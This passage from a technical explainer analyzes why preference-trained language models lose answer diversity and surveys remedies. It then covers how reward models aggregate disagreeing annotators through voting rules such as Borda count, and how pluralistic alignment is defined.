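where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the starting probabilities cancel:

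J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

Training cannot change β ln Z. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible result is therefore π*, and under it the ratio between any two answers is

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to recommend a thriller and a history, that the thriller's reward is 0.5 higher, and that β is 0.1. Training then makes the thriller exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the history. If these are the only two answers, the model names the thriller 99.3% of the time, even though a reward gap of 0.5 means, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that annotators prefer it only 62% of the time. With β at 1, the model would name the thriller 62% of the time, matching the annotators.

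Now suppose the two books have equal rewards and the starting model names the thriller 70% of the time and the history 30%. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio stays at 70:30 for any β. Training can make a rare good answer more common only by removing bad ones. If a model starts with a common good answer at 50%, a rare good answer at 1% and bad answers at 49%, removing all the bad answers leaves the good ones at 98% and 2%.

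*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a collapsed model can be the correct solution to the problem developers set. When β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes one of two answers that were equally likely before training more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because no answer the starting model could give falls to a probability of exactly zero. The probability does stay above zero, but users will effectively never see an answer with odds of one in 10⁴³.

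When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer becomes more common. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The starting model gave the lower-scoring answer 6.7 times as often as the other. Under the formula, the two are equally likely when β is about 0.13. In the simulation, the lower-scoring answer was more common when β was 0.15, and the higher-scoring answer was more common when β was 0.10.

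### Reversing the penalty

The penalty above is called reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two models, giving Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y)). This becomes very large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the starting model often gave, so many researchers expected forward KL to preserve variety. In experiments, *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) found that reverse KL typically matched human preferences better but made the text less diverse.

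GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the forward penalty, the best possible result is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, their ratio again stays where it started, so forward KL doesn't bring back rare good answers either. If the rewards differ, the higher one still wins, though less completely. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.5 and β at 0.1, the thriller gets 91% instead of 99.3%. With β at 0.001, forward KL leaves the history about 0.1%, and reverse KL leaves it practically nothing. The comparison is only rough, because the same β doesn't mean an equally strong penalty in the two formulas.

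GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on the rewards, the starting probabilities and the strength of the penalty, and much less on the direction of the KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) puts more weight on which divergence is used, and reports that replacing the usual penalty improved both single-attempt and multiple-attempt success on math problems and database queries. The two results are compatible, since a penalty that allows collapse in principle can still slow it in practice.

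*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to separate the two terms of the KL penalty so that a developer can weight each differently. One term favors spreading probability widely, and the other favors answers that the starting model often gave. If the spreading term gets twice the weight of the other, the probabilities of equally rewarded answers become proportional to the square roots of their starting probabilities, so a 70:30 split becomes about 60:40.

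### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer first sets a threshold for a good reward. Among the good answers in each batch, the one with the highest starting probability becomes the anchor, *z*. Every good answer *y* then gets the reward

r(z) + β (ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y))

and all other answers keep their own. Rarer answers get a bigger bonus. In the 70:30 example with β at 0.1, the history gets an extra 0.1 × ln(70/30), or about 0.085, which is just enough to bring the two books to 50:50. If we put the new reward into the formula for π*, the term π₀(y) cancels, so every good answer ends up equally likely.

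The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up producing only a single number. In many of the MARA runs, it produced each number about half the time.

They also trained an even smaller model on requests from WildChat and tested it on prompts from NoveltyBench. The model gave an average of 4.0 functionally distinct answers before training, about 3.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.1 or 4.6 after MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the larger gain is notable. A second reward model, not used in training, scored MARA's answers higher than those from ordinary training.

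Embedding diversity, however, fell from 0.220 before training to 0.186 or 0.193 with MARA, no better than with ordinary training, possibly because MARA makes good texts equally likely regardless of which ones share an idea. If 1,000 good texts compare time to a river and ten compare it to a thief, a model that produces each text equally often will still compare time to a river 99% of the time.

### How common answers pull ahead

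The experiment with 1 and 2 is puzzling, because both numbers had the same reward and the best possible result would have kept their starting ratio. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something during training must have made it more uneven.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the answers it happens to produce, so a common good answer gets reinforced more often than a rare one. They analyze a simple case in which a model chooses from a fixed list and training steadily raises the average reward, with no penalty. If p is an answer's current probability and r̄ is the current average reward, then

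rate of change of ln(p_a / p_b) = p_a (r_a − r̄) − p_b (r_b − r̄)

For example, a model might name the thriller 42% of the time, the history 18%, and useless books 40%. Both good books have a reward of 1 and the useless ones 0, so the average is 0.6. Each good book's reward is 0.4 above the average, but the equation multiplies this by 0.42 for the thriller and only 0.18 for the history. When training has reduced the useless books to 1%, the thriller is at about 91% and the history at 8%. The ratio of thriller to history has gone from 70:30 to about 92:8, even though the two books are equally good.

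Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. If the only remaining answers have equal rewards, none has an above-average reward, so the ratio stops changing. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective so that the best possible result is again π*. But a developer has to stop training at some point, and the model may still be far from that result.

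Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This removes the advantage of common answers, so the model ends up giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Two equally good books end up at 50:50 even if they started at 70:30, and books with rewards of 1 and 0.5 end up at 67:33. In practice, the software estimates each answer's probability from its share of a group of answers to the same request. A minimum probability keeps very rare answers from getting enormous rewards.

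The team tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which a model must find as many valid explanations of some evidence as it can. A computer can list all the valid explanations, so the test measures variety and correctness together. The baseline was GRPO, a widely used method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.

| Puzzle | Valid explanations found with GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
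|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

The 44% comes from the best of 15 settings for the group size and the minimum value. The other settings gave between 18% and 42%, so the method needs careful tuning.

A further test, on designing drug molecules, is harder to interpret because its baseline seems unusually weak. On one task, the standard method, REINVENT, failed to find 100 good molecules in 5,000 tries. In an earlier test by GX-Chen and colleagues with the same task name and threshold, it needed only about 1,400, though the setups may have differed.

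Applying inverse probability scaling to poems would raise two more difficulties. Poems are almost never identical, so a developer would have to decide which ones count as the same answer before measuring how common each answer is. The method also needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models don't provide.

### Do raters favor familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench, trace part of the problem to the people who judge the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators do too, the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

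r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

where α is the strength of this typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

so the bias raises the starting probabilities to a higher power. If α equals β, that power is 2, and two equally good answers that started at 70:30 end up at 84:16. This is worse than the unbiased case, where the ratio would have stayed the same.

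The team tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how predictable each answer was to two large models without preference training. Annotators rated the more predictable answers as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one model and 0.65 for the other, both far too large to be due to chance. These estimates also fit the result from Infinity-Chat, where predictability matched people's choices between two answers better than reward models did.

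It is less clear how much collapse a bias of this size would cause. The more predictable of two equally correct answers may really be easier to follow. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is about 100 times as large for a 100-token answer. If the bias works per token, then with β at 0.1 the power for such an answer is about 1.06, and a 70:30 split becomes only 71:29.

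Another result in the same paper suggests that preference training isn't the main cause. The team measured the embedding diversity of poems by Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example replies, and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. Biased raters cannot explain this earlier loss, although the base model's figure may be inflated because base models often wander off the task.

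### Training on quality and diversity together

A developer can make training favor variety even when the reward doesn't measure it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* does this by choosing which pairs of answers to train on. The software samples many answers to a request and scores them with a reward model. It then picks the most unusual answer from those near the top score as the preferred one, and the most ordinary from those near the bottom as the rejected one. An answer can count as unusual because its words are rare among the other answers or because the model seldom produces it.

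In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. It originally chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The experiment measured diversity across 10,000 attempts as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid replies.

| Model | Average diversity | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 45.5% |
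| After ordinary preference training | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| After Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of "45.6% more diverse" is a difference in percentage points, from 8.5% to 54.1%, so the relative increase is more than sixfold. Training for this task rewarded only valid formatting, and quality hardly changed according to a separate reward model. In the story experiments, the same reward model selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the evidence of quality there is weaker.

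*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that rewards diversity as well as quality. DARLING samples eight answers to each request and uses a classifier to decide which are functionally equivalent. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by this share, after scaling. For example, if two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug" and the other two each use a different idea, each "bug" joke has a diversity of 2/3 and each of the others has a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality of 6, the "bug" jokes get 4 points each and the others get 6.

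The team compared several methods on the same tests, but tested Diverse Preference Optimization only on the smaller model. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to those of a reference model, after adjusting for length.

| Training | Distinct answers, 8B model | Win rate, 8B model | Distinct answers, 70B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
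| Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% | | |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING scored higher even on quality than training on quality alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a model that keeps trying different answers is more likely to find better ones. GPT-4o had no part in the training reward, so the quality figures are a reasonably independent check. The diversity figures are less independent because they come from NoveltyBench, whose creators also collected the labels used to train DARLING's classifier.

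In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for one online store to check for a leather wallet and adds that they don't need the whole thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, the four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, each with a few sentences of reasons the user hadn't asked for. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, but someone who only wants the name of a store would learn nothing from the second.

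Newer work has focused on reasoning problems, where a computer can check the answers. *PRISM* (2026) notes that adding more varied solutions to the training data is not enough if training then collapses them into one dominant pattern. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) trains a model to match a target distribution and reports a quality ratio of 43.9% on a benchmark called NP-Bench, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This gain in quality doesn't show whether people would get more varied advice or stories.

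### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it for several answers in one request. A model that tells the same coffee joke whenever users ask for one joke must produce four others to fulfill a request for five different jokes.

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, tested this on school math problems, where they could check quality against the correct answers. They collected solutions in three ways: by making separate requests, by asking for a list, and by asking for one new solution after another. For Qwen3-8B, the share of distinct arithmetic steps rose from 35% with separate requests to 64% with a list and 80% one after another, while accuracy stayed at 90% or 91%. The lists contained fewer solutions, which leaves less room for repetition, but asking for one after another gave slightly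 more solutions than separate requests did. Accuracy was less stable for some other models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 94% to 73% when it gave solutions one after another.

Verbalized Sampling, the method in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper of the same name, also asks the model for a probability with each answer. A typical prompt requests five answers, drawn at random from all possible answers or only from unlikely ones. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match its real output distribution. The team argues that when a model is asked for one joke, its most typical reply is a stereotyped joke, but when it is asked for a distribution of jokes, its most typical reply resembles the variety it learned before preference training.

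They asked people to rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list alone accounts for almost all of the gain in diversity for jokes, but asking for probabilities seems to help more with poems and stories. The raters judged only diversity, and the team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. Both plain lists and the basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered quality, though less for larger models. Versions that had the model reason first or spread the answers over several turns raised quality for the larger models.

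Liu and colleagues found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with a known list of answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 90% of the list, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 69%. The probabilities probably did not cause this gap, because a version of that prompt without them covered 68%. For Llama 8B, the original prompt covered 79%, compared with 72% without the probabilities and 89% for the plain request.

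Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, tested these methods on more recent models, using 100 questions from Infinity-Chat and ten answers to each. They split the answers into separate claims and measured the share of claims whose embeddings did not closely match those of any earlier claim. A language model graded quality from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed with average human ratings almost as well as a single person's ratings did. Each cell in the table gives the share of distinct claims, then the quality.

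| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 47%, 4.59 | 51%, 4.58 | 32%, 3.64 | 45%, 3.86 |
| One after another | 59%, 4.51 | 67%, 4.45 | 70%, 3.64 | 58%, 3.47 |
| Plain list | 77%, 4.06 | 84%, 3.42 | 78%, 2.57 | 90%, 2.83 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 68%, 4.45 | 82%, 3.60 | 82%, 3.09 | 83%, 3.05 |
| DIVERGE | 77%, 4.46 | 82%, 4.34 | 82%, 3.52 | 78%, 3.66 |

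Verbalized Sampling lowered quality by only 0.14 points for GPT-5.1 but by 0.5 to 1.0 points for the other models. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that stronger models lose less. Some of the loss may come from shorter answers. For the two GPT-5 models, the output for ten separate answers cost about 12 cents and a list of ten about 1 cent, so the listed answers must have been much shorter. A judge that looks for supporting evidence will probably mark short answers down, and short answers also have fewer claims to repeat.

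DIVERGE, the team's own system, looks for a viewpoint that its earlier answers missed, searches the web for evidence about it, and then writes the next answer. Its answers were close in quality to those from separate requests on all four models, but ten answers took about half an hour, compared with 38 seconds for Verbalized Sampling, and cost almost 15 times as much. The extra time and cost seem worthwhile for the weaker models, but on GPT-5.1, Verbalized Sampling matched DIVERGE on quality and embedding diversity and scored lower only on the share of distinct claims.

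## Combining many people's preferences into one reward

Developers usually train one reward model on many annotators' pooled choices, without identifying who made each choice. If a thriller fan and a poetry lover pick different books from the same pair, the model must still give each book a single score. The training procedure implicitly contains a rule for settling such disagreements.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. In an election, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

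### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training raises an answer's score as long as the formula predicts fewer wins than people actually gave that answer, and lowers it if the formula predicts more. The scores settle when the two totals match. For every answer *a*,

Σ_c P(a over c) = Σ_c 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_c)))

The left side is the actual share of wins for *a* against each answer *c*, summed over all *c*, and the right side is the total that the scores predict. Comparing *a* with itself counts as half a win on both sides. Including this term makes the right side the same increasing function of r_a for every answer *a*, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

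The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this matching condition back to the mathematician Zermelo. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. The survey describes a proof that a reward model restricted in this way can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better. An actual reward model may therefore fail to match the Borda count ranking that training aims for.

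### What the comparisons leave out

Suppose each of the 100 train travelers always picks the book they would rate higher when shown two. The table shows how many travelers prefer the book in each row to the book in each column.

| Book | Bestseller | History | Thriller | Poetry | Total share of wins | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | | 65% | 60% | 75% | 2.00 | 6.0 |
| History | 35% | | 60% | 75% | 1.70 | 4.7 |
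| Thriller | 40% | 40% | | 40% | 1.20 | 4.8 |
| Poetry | 25% | 25% | 60% | | 1.10 | 3.7 |

The scores that best fit these choices are about 0.53 for the bestseller, 0.21 for the history, −0.31 for the thriller and −0.42 for the poetry. The history scores well above the thriller, although the thriller has the higher average rating. The 25 poetry readers only slightly prefer the history, rating it 3 and the thriller 2. But each of their choices counts as much as a choice by a thriller reader, who rates the thriller 9 and the history 2.

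The loss can also change which book comes first. If every reader rated the bestseller 4 instead of 6, the thriller would have the highest average rating, at 4.8. Every reader would make the same choices as before, since 4 is still above their ratings for the two books they like least. The reward model would therefore be trained on the same data and would still put the bestseller first.

One set of scores may not fit even the choices it was estimated from. Here the scores predict that 53% of readers would pick the thriller over the poetry, but only 40% do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model that can explain each person's choices may not be able to explain the whole population's.

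*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can also fail to choose an answer that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A's total is 1.2 and B's is 1.4, so B wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can exploit this rule by lying. If the 35 history readers claimed to like the bestseller least, its total would fall from 2.00 to 1.30, and the history would win with its unchanged 1.70.

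Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which spares most students a small annoyance but may leave a few unable to afford college.

Comparisons give the same order as average utility in some cases, for instance if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Small, random differences in judgment may roughly meet this condition, but the books don't, because readers agree about the bestseller and differ enormously about the thriller. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited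 data.

### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

A reward model trained on many people's preferences in effect combines them by a voting rule, even if its developers never chose one. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, which has compared voting rules for decades. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. These are reasonable hopes, but the paper does not test them.

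The choice of rule can change the winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three candidates, Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A, and ranked pairs elects B. No rule is ideal. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking must do at least one of three things: override a unanimous preference, make one person a dictator, or let the group's order of two options depend on how people rank other options.

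Borda count does the last of these, which causes trouble when a language model supplies the options. Suppose the pool contains two more thrillers so similar to the first that readers split evenly between any two of them. Each thriller's total rises by 1.0, to 2.20. The poetry beats each new thriller 60 to 40, so its total rises by 1.2, to 2.30. It now leads the thrillers, although no reader has changed their mind. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them. This requires a measure of how close two answers are, so it still depends on deciding when two answers really differ, which is difficult.

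Developers who keep only the majority's choice for each pair replace Borda count with the Copeland rule, perhaps without meaning to. The Copeland rule ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority. The bestseller beats three others, the history two, the poetry one and the thriller none. The thriller therefore comes last, even though it is the largest group's favorite and has the second-highest average rating.

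### How far average welfare can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much these losses can lower people's average utility. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utilities multiplied by a number *s*. The larger *s* is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. When *s* is 5, somebody who gives one answer a 1 and another a 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

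If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is about 2.5 when *s* is 5. The proof imagines a minority who love one answer and care for nothing else, and a majority who mildly like everything except that answer. Suppose the minority is 20% of the population and the majority's mild liking is worth 0.1. The minority's favorite then has an average utility of 0.20 and every other answer has 0.08. But people's choices split almost exactly 50:50 on every pair, because the minority chooses its favorite nearly every time and the majority leans only slightly the other way. No amount of such data reveals which answer is the good one.

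Standard reward training can do worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the figure above, or about 6.4 when *s* is 5. With a limit on that movement, the distortion can grow exponentially with *s*. This happens when annotators mostly compare answers with one that the starting model almost never writes. The scores then reflect how each answer fares against that one, and may misrank the others. Because the limit prevents training from making the rare answer common, the result depends on how those scores rank the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen if the compared answers come from the same model that the developer then trains.

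An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. Without using scores, it seeks a model whose answers people prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time, on average. The resulting model does not necessarily give varied answers. In the book example, it would recommend the bestseller every time, because a majority prefers the bestseller to each of the other books. It mixes its answers only when every answer would lose a majority vote to some other answer, as when a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

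All these figures are worst cases, and real users may lose much less. Still, they show that a reward model can fail to track average welfare however much data it is trained on.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

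where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that something the model can't see, such as the annotator's taste, affects how good the answer is. The evidence for this is indirect, since an even split between two answers fits equal means with any spread. The model has to infer the spread from how each answer does against others.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had judged which of two replies was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. The reward model was not told which question each annotator had answered. When it was trained on one kind of judgment, differences between replies accounted for 77% or 89% of the variation in its scores, depending on the kind. On the combined data this fell to 53%, which indicated that the judgments also depended on information the model lacked.

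The team then tested jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful reply higher for 25% of the prompts. Ranking replies by the low end of their range cut this to 20% in one version and 13% in another, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The team tested only the reward models' rankings, not chatbots trained on them.

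Pessimistic scoring makes sense when some annotators have spotted a danger. It would be a mistake for book recommendations, because it favors a bestseller that nobody dislikes over the books that some people love. A developer could instead treat a wide range of scores as a sign that the question needs more than one answer.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) try to find the groups behind the disagreement. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best explains that person's choices. They then retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeat the two steps until the groups are stable. At each step of training the language model, they find the group with the lowest reward and adjust the model to raise it.

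GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. With equal numbers in each group, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than chance. In a test with 50 prompts and another pair of groups, a language model trained on the ten-to-one data beat the untrained model 56% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 58% and 56%.

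Protecting the minority did not make the majority worse off in that test. But the simulated annotators fell into two clear groups, which real people may not, and the method requires data on which choices came from the same person. It also has to compare one group's reward with another's, which is unreliable because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.

With ratings on a common scale, the rule works as intended. It recommends the bestseller, which every group rates 6, while at least one group rates each other book 2 or less. If every group rated the bestseller 4, the rule would favor varying the recommendation, because naming the thriller 39% of the time and the history and the poetry about 30% each would give every group an average of 4.4.

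### Several rewards in the right proportions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid having to identify anybody. They train a small set of reward models and give each one a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. They measure its error by

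average over pairs of (weight preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

Three reward models that each rank the books as one group of readers does, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, would have an error of zero. The best single ranking has an error of 0.12.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. The number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the acceptable error. Developers can also drop models with extreme rankings without losing much accuracy. The team trains the first model on the observed shares, then trains each new model on the remaining errors and adjusts the weights. On four datasets, three of them with human annotators, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single ranking could achieve.

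A fixed ranking is a weaker baseline than it may seem, because a single Bradley-Terry model also predicts shares, with an error of only 0.007 for the books. The comparison is still relevant, because a language model trained hard to maximize the score will use little more than the ranking.

The method can match how people split on every pair and still misrepresent what they like best. Suppose half of a population ranks three books A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50, and B is nobody's favorite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits 50:50, but B is the favorite of half the population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that such questions cannot be answered from pairs alone, and that developers would need to ask people to rank or choose among larger sets.

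### A short list that represents people in proportion

Another approach looks for a few answers that together represent the population, instead of scoring each answer for the whole population. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed this approach to summarize public opinion. If 100 people are to share five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. The list is unfair if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement, even one nobody has written yet, at or above a certain level, while they all rate the statements assigned to them below that level.

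By this standard, a list of three books can't be the bestseller repeated three times, because the 40 thriller readers are more than a third of the population and all of them would rate the thriller 9 and the bestseller 6. The 25 poetry readers are too few to claim a place on a list of three, but they can claim one on a list of four, where each place stands for 25 people.

A language model can draft new statements for people with similar views and predict how well a new statement would represent each person, based on what that person has said. One test involved five statements and 100 people. In each round, the software searched for a statement that 20 of the remaining participants would rate highly, added it to the list and set those 20 people aside.

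The team tried this in August 2024 with GPT-4o and the views of 100 US residents on abortion. Another 100 residents rated the resulting statements, and the team then matched each resident to a statement, in equal groups. Of these residents, 84 had said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote directly from the same responses. The gap is small, and the matching raised both figures because the team chose it to maximize the ratings. The team also looked for the largest group that could complain by pointing to a statement on the other list. This group had five people for the team's list and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation.

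### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption behind all these methods that an AI system should give people what they prefer. They deny that preferences adequately represent what people value, or that being rational simply means satisfying one's preferences. They argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

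The college chatbot example supports this view. An adviser's job includes telling students about aid they may qualify for, whether or not most students enjoy reading about it. A developer who trained the chatbot to that standard would not need to measure how strongly anyone felt. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) take a related view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that societies hold together through norms and ways of resolving conflict, even though their members never come to share the same goals.

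One reply is that people will disagree about the standards too. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues make this point about "constitutions", the written principles that some developers use to train models. Somebody has to combine different people's principles into one document and decide what happens when two principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues add that social choice theory covers judgments about propositions as well as tastes. If the stakeholders do not all agree, they will need a voting rule or something like one.

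Standards also leave many answers open. "Help the traveler find a book they will enjoy" is a good standard for a reading assistant, but the assistant can't follow it without learning what the traveler likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal still has an advantage, because readers who would never agree on a book might easily agree that the assistant should ask about their tastes or offer a list. Standards therefore seem useful for deciding how a system should treat people who differ, but their preferences seem a better guide to what each of them should get.

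### When everyone must get the same answer

A list doesn't help if the 100 travelers all have to listen to the same audiobook over the train's loudspeakers. Somebody must choose one for all of them.

Better data would help. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. The time people take to choose may also show how much they care.

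Even with complete ratings, the best book would depend on how the ratings were combined. If everyone rated the bestseller 4, the thriller would have the highest average, but the bestseller would be best for whoever fares worst. Both conclusions assume that one reader's 9 means as much as another's, which can't be confirmed by asking each reader to compare books. Giving more weight to strong feelings would have helped the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone still has to decide whose strong feelings should count, and how much.

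## Three ways to represent people who disagree

A chatbot can give different people different answers, or give one person several. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) described three ways for a language model to do this, and later work on pluralistic alignment has largely adopted its terms.

### The definitions

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A developer can add restrictions, such as safety rules. The set of reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term political scientists use for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.

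The three forms of pluralism are then:

- Overton pluralism: the model's reply contains or synthesizes every answer in the Overton window.
- Steerable pluralism: when someone specifies a perspective, the model's reply is consistent with that perspective or follows from it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

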